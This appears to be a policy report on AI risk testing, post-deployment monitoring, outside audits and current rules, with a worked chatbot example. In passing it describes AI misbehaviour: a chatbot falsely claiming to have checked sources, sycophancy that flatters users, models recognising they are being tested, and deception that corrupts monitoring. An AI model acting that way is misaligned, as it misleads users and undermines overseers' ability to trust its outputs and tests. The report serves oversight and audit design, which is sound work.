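| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Names of the outside parties it contracts to evaluate risks | 5 |

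Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published risk tests. Those four and Amazon named outside evaluators. Wan and colleagues think the gap between capability and risk testing is partly commercial, because good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could be used against the company in court.

A high score on a published test may reflect memory more than ability if the model saw the questions during training. No company disclosed enough for a reader to rule this out.

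The index can also understate or overstate how much testing takes place. Google got no credit for naming outside evaluators, but it may have used some without saying so. OpenAI got credit for its risk tests of o3, but the index covers only flagship models, so it does not reflect OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in the same month without a system card.

The companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because several companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The scoring had also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made some stricter. They had also added companies that had never taken part, including two from China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also says that transparency declined in 2025, but this is almost certainly the same finding, not a second measurement.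 It adds that developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

The companies averaged 43% in the transparency index's post-deployment monitoring category. Its seven indicators cover practices such as paying people who report flaws, stating a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, and disclosing security incidents. None covers whether a company searches its own traffic for failures, so the score mostly measures how open companies are to hearing from outsiders and telling them what has gone wrong.

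The four companies that scored zero in that category were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. A better channel for reports probably wouldn't have helped much with Grok's sexualised images, because xAI could already see them.

No company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Outsiders who collect incidents therefore lack exposure data.

### How many organisations monitor systems in use

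Data on how many organisations monitor their AI systems are much weaker. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, report that fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that only 9% of small firms do. They attribute these figures to a 2025 survey by Gradient Flow, a technology publisher, but don't give the sample size or the wording of the question. The wording matters because a firm that glances at a dashboard once a month and a firm that reads a random sample of conversations every day could both truthfully say they monitor their systems.

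A different 9% figure comes from medicine. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release. They took the figure from an earlier review, and Williams and Scurrell cite Dolin and colleagues for it, so both papers rely on the same count.

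Reviews of this kind usually depend on the documents that accompany a device's approval, which give little detail. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers every AI device that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. For most devices, neither the public summary nor a journal article gave the study's design or timing, and safety risks were reported for only 6.1%. The manufacturers must have known how they had tested their devices. If they left that out of the summary, they may have left out monitoring plans too, so the true share of devices with a plan could be higher than 9%.

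According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify the software and check the modifications. This newer figure does not measure progress in detecting failures, because a manufacturer can plan its own updates carefully and still not notice that its device works badly on a new group of patients.

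Manufacturers must report serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. On monitoring, the agency has issued only a 2025 draft guidance, under which manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*.

The injury reports are too incomplete to fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found many fields empty and others inaccurate or vague. The database also has no field for some of the main risks of AI, such as training data that do not resemble a hospital's patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* also found that about 5.2% of the AI devices had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower than the rates for other devices, but the flaws in the database make this result difficult to interpret.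 The AI devices may be safer, or staff may blame the illness or themselves when a prediction is wrong and never think of the software as a faulty device.

### New York's law on hiring audits

New York City, unlike most places, requires outsider audits of software that employers use to screen candidates. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

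The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, using an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

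A good ratio can also hide unequal treatment, because the city's rules allow several employers to share one audit based on their combined data. Suppose two employers each receive 100 applications from men and 100 from women. At one, the tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, and at the other it passes 30% of men and 50% of women. Combined, it passes 40% of each, so the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1.0 even though the tool strongly favours men at one company and women at the other.

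Few employers published disclosures under New York City's law on AI in hiring. Researchers at Cornell University checked 391 companies and found disclosures from only 18, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found only 44 reports covering 116 audits, which included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

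The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is violating the law, has concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or has no tool.

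### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

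The state's auditors found these by being more thorough than the city. They did not need better access, since companies had published the audits. The city had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted its own technology office, but the Comptroller found that it used neither when judging possible violations. The result therefore supports only the weak claim, but it shows how much two observers' findings can differ even when they look at the same documents.

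The 17 are only potential violations, and nobody has ruled on them. The city said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Both accounts come from firms that sell employers advice on this law, which gives the firms an interest in making enforcement sound imminent.

The comparison is a poor guide to how many violations remain, because the city found only one problem. If that problem was among the state's 17, the capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of $1 \times 17 / 1 = 17$, which would mean that the state had found everything. If it was not, the formula divides by zero. Neither agency could find problems at companies outside the 32, all of which had at least published an audit.

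The city mainly waited for complaints. In a small test of this system, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line and posed as complainants. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Better call handling would have a limited effect, because the kind of bias the law targets shows up only in selection rates across many people. A rejected applicant knows about only one rejection. Applicants may notice that an employer failed to tell them about the software, but they cannot easily tell that the software was unfair.

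The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants and more consultation with its technology office. But it declined to look for non-compliance proactively, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state had found, and the Comptroller couldn't make it do so.

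A separate state audit of the city's own use of AI found in 2026 that the city similarly relies on its agencies to report honestly which tools they use (City & State, 2026). A city spokesman responded that the latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI, and finding out which would require checking an agency's systems against its report.

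### What the rules ask for

Rules for the developers of the most capable models have multiplied since 2025. The table lists the main ones as of early December 2026 and what each requires for the three checks.

| Rule | Status | Pre-deployment test | Post-deployment monitoring | Outsider audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Binding since August 2025; enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026 | Developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Developer must track and report serious incidents | Not required, though the Commission can carry out its own evaluation |
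| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Published July 2025; a voluntary way to comply with the Act | Developer assesses listed risks before release | Developer gathers evidence on those risks in use | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer publishes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment | Developer reports critical safety incidents to the state | Not required; developer says how far outsiders were involved |
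| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | Developer publishes a report before releasing a new or modified model | Developer updates its safety framework every year | Required every year |
| US executive order on AI security | Signed June 2026; voluntary for developers | Covered by the government's tests | None | Government may test a model up to 30 days before release |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Controls on capabilities and alignment during training | The same controls during deployment | External auditor to be hired by December 31, 2026 |

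The EU's code has the most detailed provisions on outside evaluators, but two exceptions weaken them. A developer does not have to use outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code were slightly more transparent than those that had not. The code almost certainly did not cause this difference, because the companies' reports for the index date from May and June 2025, before the code was published, and more open companies were probably more willing to sign.

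Illinois is the only jurisdiction in the table with a binding requirement for an outside audit. Its law sets rules on what auditors can see and what must be published afterwards. Other states are preparing for audits but do not yet require them. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on several of the bills, describes two new California laws. One has a state agency convene groups to write standards for auditors, and the other creates a register and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia has asked a commission to propose a licensing system.

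The federal government has preferred to request testing rather than require it. The June order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported, and emphasises cybersecurity. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that broader AI safety was not the centrepiece.

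### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is the closest that US federal policy has come to combining internal and external checks. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
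- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

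Under this schedule, the companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards that the auditor would presumably test them against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so it could meet on time with very little to review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could meet every deadline without an auditor having examined anything.

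The accord creates no legal requirement. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord could still change practice at some companies more than others. According to the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic and OpenAI had published risk tests at release and named outside evaluators, while Google, Meta and xAI had done neither and Nvidia had declined to take part. Hiring an auditor by a public deadline would be a visible step for these last four companies. But the accord does not cover Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

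The accord also gives the external auditor a narrow job, which is to assess whether the company's controls work. This could reveal a monitor that nobody reads or a test that staff skipped before a launch. But an auditor who checks only existing controls will not look for failures that the company has no control for, and several failures in the previous sections were of that kind. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an auditor could have found all its tests in good order.

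### Failures that nobody has to look for

Taken together, the rules put the most emphasis on assessment by the developer before release and the least on monitoring. Outside audits are spreading quickly, though mostly through promises. After release, the binding rules mainly require companies to report serious incidents rather than search for failures, so a company that never looks for failures will have fewer incidents to report.

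The thresholds are high as well. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Williams and Scurrell argue that such thresholds in California and the EU are one reason public incident counts are severe underestimates. Thresholds make sense for a regulator with a small staff, but they leave out failures that do modest harm to very many people, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or reinforces their delusions. Anthropic measured how often its model risked doing this, but no rule in the table plainly requires other companies to do the same. The EU's code comes closest, because it lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess.

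The rules in the table also poorly cover failures that arise in a particular workplace, because they apply to the company that develops a model, which may know nothing about the hospital or employer that uses it. An AI scribe that omits details about patients' mental health can escape all of these rules, because the language model's developer does not make the scribe, and the scribe's vendor does not develop a frontier model. The EU's Act has separate provisions for high-risk uses such as hiring, which require the supplier to monitor the system after sale. In the United States, the clinic that buys the scribe is often the only party able to compare the notes with what patients said, and none of these rules requires it to do so.

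## What a layered assessment regime would need

Adding more checks would not by itself close gaps like the one around AI scribes, because several checks can cover the same failures and leave others to nobody. In a layered regime, the organisations involved decide which check is responsible for which failure, and each check passes its findings to the others. That would take six things:

1. A written list that assigns each kind of failure to a check.
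2. Forecasts that developers make before release and score afterwards.
3. Data collection that operators design before launch.
4. Channels through which outsiders can report flaws without legal risk.
5. Audits with deep access and a stated level of assurance.
6. Named triggers for retesting, restricting or withdrawing a system.

Most of these exist only as proposals or in partial form, so the case for combining them rests more on reasoning than on results.

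### One chatbot and three failures

Imagine a chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a day. Before each release, its developer replays a million recent conversations with the new model, using the deployment simulation described earlier. After release, an automated monitor reads a random 100,000 conversations a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both recognise every faulty reply that a reader of the conversation could recognise. The chatbot has three faults:

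- In 1 of every 2,000 conversations, it claims to have checked a source that it never opened.
- In 1 of every 5 million, it tells someone that two particular medicines are safe to take together when they are not.
- It confuses a plumber with a convicted fraudster of the same name and warns potential customers against him.

| | False source check | Dangerous medicine advice | The plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
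| Expected cases in a million simulated conversations | 500 | 0.2 | No visible sign |
| Cases per day in live use | 5,000 | 2 | Unknown |
| Expected cases in the monitor's daily sample | 50 | 0.02, or one every 50 days | No visible sign |
| Who will probably find it | The developer, before release | A user or pharmacist, or eventually the operator | The plumber |

The developer has only an 18% chance of seeing the medicine failure before release:

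$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.18$$

Simulating 15 million conversations would raise that to 95%, but no number of conversations would help the plumber. The false warnings are in the logs, but they read like any other warning about a tradesman, and he loses the work outside the chat. He doesn't use the chatbot, so he can't press its thumbs-down button. He needs a complaint channel that is open to people without an account.

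Once somebody finds a failure, the other checks become much more useful. Suppose a pharmacist reports the medicine advice, and the operator learns that people ask about this pair of medicines 20 times a day and get a wrong answer 10% of the time. The operator can then search all its traffic for the two names instead of sampling, and staff can read all 20 conversations each day.

Ten days of such conversations give the developer 200 test cases for the next model. If that model answers all 200 safely, the rule of three puts its failure rate on this question below 1.5%, or about two failures a week at most. The developer would need to replay 100 million random conversations to reach the same bound. However, the model could still be wrong about a pair of medicines other than this one.

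Each check has something that the others lack:

| From | To | What it passes on | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment test | Monitoring | Expected failure rates, and the method of counting | About 5,000 false source checks a day |
| Monitoring | Pre-deployment test | Real conversations that went wrong | 200 questions about the two medicines |
| Outsiders | Monitoring | A failure that nobody was looking for | The plumber's name, as a search term |
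| Monitoring | Outsiders | Counts of failures and of opportunities for them | How many people received the false warning |
| Outsider audit | Pre-deployment test | Mistakes in the tests themselves | A grader that accepts any reply with a link in it |

### Assigning failures to checks

The list in the first requirement would have a row for each kind of failure, naming the check mainly responsible for it, a backup, the evidence each check needs, and the person who receives the results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains something close to this, a matrix of each party's responsibilities at each stage of a system's life. A company would have to add the kinds of failure to it. The paper also provides interview questions for finding out whether people did what the matrix assigned to them.

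Writing the list is useful partly because it shows which failures have no check. The chatbot's developer might list "false statements about real people" and discover that it has no test, monitor or complaint form for them. It would then have to create one or record that it has none.

Current rules would be a poor starting point for the list. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks from advanced AI into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. In their comparison, developers' own policies and the EU's code of practice only partly cover the last group, and the California and New York laws do not cover it. The four groups also leave out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

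As the covariance model showed, layering does little if the layers share their blind spots. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, only 1 failure in 1,000 gets past all three. If they use the same AI judge, and its mistakes cause half of each check's misses, about 50 in 1,000 get past all three.

The list should therefore record which judge, test data and assumptions each check relies on. Using another company's AI judge may not be enough, since models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes. For medical advice, a better backup would be a pharmacist who reads a sample of the conversations.

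### Forecasts that can be scored

A developer has little reason to forecast carefully if nobody compares the forecast with what happened. Under the second requirement, the developer would tell an outsider before release how often it expects each failure to occur and how it will count failures, and the outsider would keep that record. The developer would later publish the results from live use.

OpenAI's work on deployment simulation shows that this is feasible. The researchers revised their forecasts after release, which shows why an outsider should hold the record. They disclosed the revisions, but a company with a launch to defend might not. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, as many scientists do. Developers could do the same.

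In the example, the simulation finds 500 false source checks in a million conversations, which gives a forecast of roughly 4,600 to 5,400 a day after allowing for chance. If the live figure is 9,000, the developer should look for a difference between its test environment and the real product, or a change in how people use the chatbot. The discrepancy also casts doubt on the developer's other forecasts, because the same flaw in the test environment may have distorted them.

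For the medicine advice, the most likely result is no cases, which would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million, or 30 a day. The developer could claim success whether the true number was two or 25 a day. Scoring forecasts therefore improves knowledge of common failures much more than of rare ones.

The grader's mistakes affect both the forecast and the live results, so an auditor could also test the grader by slipping 100 conversations with known failures into the material it grades and counting how many it misses.

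### Data to collect from the first day

Operators often collect data to debug a product or satisfy a regulator, and only later try to use it to show that the product is safe. Lin and colleagues propose that operators instead start from the claim they will want to make and write an "evaluation contract" that sets out the evidence needed to support it. The contract defines the failure, the number of opportunities for it, the users and conditions the claim covers, and how events enter the record. It also states who can see the data and who chooses the comparison.

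Suppose the chatbot's operator wants to show that a new model makes fewer false claims to have checked a source than the old one. The rate per conversation could fall simply because people started asking for fewer sources, so a fair comparison needs the number of replies that cite a source. The operator must also record which model and standing instructions produced each reply, and which web pages the chatbot actually opened. Most of this information can't be reconstructed later if it isn't recorded at the time.

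Lin and colleagues developed the idea from self-driving cars and describe it as conceptual. It may be harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people use for purposes nobody listed before launch.

Detailed records also threaten users' privacy. Suppose the operator deletes conversations after 30 days, and nobody outside reports the medicine advice. The monitor takes 50 days on average to find a case, and by then about 100 people have received the advice. The operator can still find and warn roughly 60 of them, but it has deleted its records of the other 40. Keeping conversations longer would let the operator warn those 40 too, but it would also make other users' private chats more likely to leak.

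An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping anonymous counts for years and full conversations for weeks. The counts are enough to measure a failure rate, but the operator can't use them to work out whom to warn. How long the operator keeps full conversations should depend on the harm that a late warning could still prevent.

Giving auditors access compromises privacy less, because they rarely need to take the data away. Brundage and colleagues describe secure environments in which auditors run their analyses on protected machines. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, but only on small AI systems that were not in public use.

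### Letting outsiders report flaws

People who find a flaw in an AI system often don't know whom to tell, and they may face legal trouble if they looked for it deliberately. Longpre and 33 co-authors, including specialists in software security and law, propose three remedies: a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports and protect the people who make them, and better ways of passing reports to everyone affected.

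In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose that a report identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy it violates. For a faulty output, the report should also include how often the output appears, which would help an operator distinguish a rare fault from one that occurs 5,000 times a day.

The legal protection is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its published rules for testing. Without one, terms of service can deter researchers, because many prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and an audit may require both. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Longpre and Appel also want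 companies to pay for reports of safety flaws, since existing reward schemes often cover only security.

Flaws can also affect several companies at once. If the chatbot learned its mistake about the two medicines from a popular web page, other chatbots may have learned it too, and the pharmacist can't be expected to contact every developer. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would forward reports to developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies, and eventually to the public. The center would delay publication of sensitive flaws until companies had time to fix them. But it would then hold a list of unrepaired flaws in many products, which attackers would want to steal.

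The form suits a researcher better than it suits the plumber, who may have only a customer's account of what the chatbot said and can't give a failure rate or cite a policy. A complaint channel for people like him should ask for little more than a name and a description, and leave the operator to search its logs. The operator could then tell him how many people saw the false warning without revealing who they were.

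Complaint channels that are easy to use also attract mistaken and malicious complaints. A fraudster might ask the operator to suppress accurate warnings, so somebody has to check each complaint before acting on it.

### Audits that state their limits

An auditor with access to the operator's records could check whether the first four requirements work in practice. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs are their own estimates from January 2026 and are very uncertain.

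| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; a few internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; incident records; staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
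| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or employee | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware and premises | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommended the first level as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They did not think the third and fourth levels were feasible yet.

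In a level 1 audit of the chatbot, the auditors would need only a few weeks to find the false source checks, since 6,000 random prompts give a 95% chance of seeing one. They would almost certainly miss the medicine advice and could not learn about the plumber. A useful report would therefore state which failure rates the auditors could have detected, as well as what they found.

The most serious objection to audits is that they can make people trust an AI system too much. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. It cited New York City's law on hiring software as an audit requirement too narrow to change much.

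An audit report can be accurate and up to date and still leave readers with the wrong conclusion about a company. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors might examine the company's flagship chatbot while a riskier version runs for a single customer.

Vague language makes this worse. Bogen (2025) notes in *Assessing AI* that people use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord requires independent assessment without defining who may carry it out or what independence means. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope, or even help design the controls it later reviews, and customers could take its report as approval of the whole system. The criticism is sound, although Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards.

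Stating an audit's level helps only if people read it. A company can announce that it has passed an audit and mention the level only in a footnote. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call a level 1 assessment an audit, so using the word for AI may itself reassure people too much.

Auditors also need to be free to report bad news. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that pay never depends on the findings, and that people wait before moving between jobs at the auditor and the developer. The industry standard AEF-1 already contains some rules of this kind.

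*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. These gaps could distort a finding, though they are not evidence that any has been distorted. The hope of future access is still a real problem because it affects even evaluators who refuse payment.

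One solution is to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund their work. That would remove the financial pressure, but evaluators would still need the developer's cooperation unless a law or contract guaranteed them access.

The cost of an audit matters much more for small companies than for large ones. A $1 million audit of the example chatbot would cost about 27 cents per thousand conversations over a year. The same audit would cost a scribe vendor with 10,000 consultations a day about 27 cents per consultation. Smaller companies might share audits of common components, such as a language model they all license, and pay separately only for tests of their own products.

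Audits that last months could also delay releases. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing how often each assessment happens on how fast its subject changes. Auditors might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine a major release when it happens, and use automated tools to watch for daily changes. The company could then release updates without waiting for a full audit every time, but it would need auditors who stay involved between reports.

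### Deciding in advance when to act

Finding a failure helps only if the operator acts on it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 reports by outside evaluators. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, and only one led to binding action.

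The 86% figure may overstate how often companies ignored a finding, since some could have fixed a problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. But outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, so they don't know whether to test again.

Named triggers would commit an operator to a response before it knows how inconvenient the response will be. For the chatbot, they might look like this:

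| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its filters | Repeat every test that the change could affect |
| 75 or more false source checks in a day's sample | Investigate within a day, and restore the previous version if the cause is unclear |
| One confirmed case of the medicine advice | Block the answer the same day, search the logs and warn the users |
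| One confirmed complaint from a non-user | Search for similar answers and correct them |
| The same dangerous failure after a fix | Withdraw the feature until an outsider has tested it |

The second trigger is based on the forecast of 50 cases in each day's sample. If the true rate stayed the same, chance would produce 75 or more cases only about once in five years. If the rate doubled, the sample would reach 75 on the first day more than 99% of the time. Real traffic varies with weekdays and school holidays, so an operator would need some weeks of live data to set the threshold well. No such calculation works for the medicine advice, so a single case should be enough.

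Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits, which they call live certification. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed materially. There is no agreement yet on what counts as material. If every small edit to a chatbot's instructions cancelled its certificate, the company would never have one, but a loose definition would keep the certificate valid even after the product was no longer the one the auditors examined.

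A layered regime also needs someone with the authority to act on its findings. If the head of the product alone decides whether to withdraw it, the decision rests with the person who has the most to lose from a withdrawal. A board committee or regulator could decide instead, though either would be slower in an emergency.

### Harms that cannot wait for monitoring

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened to someone. If a monitor reads a share $s$ of conversations and recognises every failure it reads, the expected number of failures up to the first detection is $1/s$. The example monitor reads 1%, so about 100 failures occur by the time it detects one, however rare the failure is. That many failures take half an hour to occur for false source checks and 50 days for the medicine advice.

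Even an operator who read every conversation would catch a failure only after it had happened once. That is acceptable when a chatbot invents a source, because the operator can apologise and correct it, but not when it might give someone working instructions for a biological weapon, because the first case could kill many people. Developers have to deal with irreversible harms like this before release.

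A clean test result is not enough to rule out such harms, because the failure may be rare and the model may recognise that it is being tested. The developer also needs a positive reason to think the harm will not occur. It might show that the model lacks the necessary knowledge even with its safeguards removed, or that skilled attackers could not get past a filter that blocks answers before users see them. Engineers call this kind of structured argument and its supporting evidence a safety case, and auditors can check its assumptions one by one.

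Between testing and full use, a developer can do a staged release, giving a new model to a small group before everyone else. Suppose the chatbot's new version first goes to 1% of users, who have 100,000 conversations a day. The monitor can read all of them with no extra work. It would still take 50 days on average to find the medicine failure, but by then one person would have received the advice instead of 100.

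Few companies would wait that long. In a two-week trial, the operator would see about 700 false source checks but have only a 24% chance of seeing the medicine failure. A small trial would also reveal little about harms that develop over months, and the early users may be more careful or more expert than the public. Even testing with real users doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed.

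Waiting also does harm if the new version fixes the medicine mistake, because the old version gives about 60 more people dangerous advice during each extra month of testing. Developers should therefore be able to release a narrow safety fix quickly, but should test a model with new abilities for longer.

The US government's voluntary 30-day scheme is also a form of staged release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that it covers some critical infrastructure operators as well as the government, and that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. A power company could use that month to find and repair weaknesses in its software before attackers have the same model. But the scheme examines national security risks, according to Newsday (2026), so it would not help the plumber or find the medicine mistake.

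In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump to release the framework for these reviews, which the government had not yet published. Details of a working cyberattack should stay secret, but operators and auditors can't continue from where the government's tests stopped unless they at least know which kinds of failure it tested for.

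Open-weight models are the hardest case for a layered regime because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw private copies. This makes any harm that someone could cause with the weights irreversible. Tests before release should therefore include attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes, and should assume that some users will remove any filter around it.

Partial monitoring is still possible because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies and apps that keep their own logs. A Disclosure Coordination Center could send reports of flaws to these hosts and app providers, and each could fix or block its own copy. Outsiders can also examine the weights without anyone's permission, which helps them find failures but doesn't help them remove copies already in circulation.

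### What medicine and aviation can teach

Drug regulators have combined checks before and after release for decades. If no one in a trial of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three only shows that the effect is probably rarer than 1 in 1,000. A medicine that millions of people take could still harm thousands of them. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors and patients after approval, and can change a drug's warnings or take it off the market.

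The comparison supports using all three checks, but AI differs from medicines in ways that make each check harder. A chatbot may change every week, whereas a tablet's ingredients stay the same after the trial. People can also ask a general chatbot about anything, while regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* notes that such uses are difficult to predict. A chatbot may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. However, an operator can correct every hosted copy of its chatbot overnight, while a drug company can't correct tablets that people already have.

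Aviation already uses certificates that depend on stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues note that an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. Aircraft designs and airlines change slowly enough for regulators to review important changes individually. AI developers make far more changes, and often can't tell in advance which ones will affect a system's behaviour.

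Air accidents are also hard to miss, so investigators know to look for a cause. But someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot about two medicines may fall ill days later and never connect the illness with the advice. Copying aviation's investigation methods would help after a known incident, but AI operators would still have to search for failures that nobody has reported.
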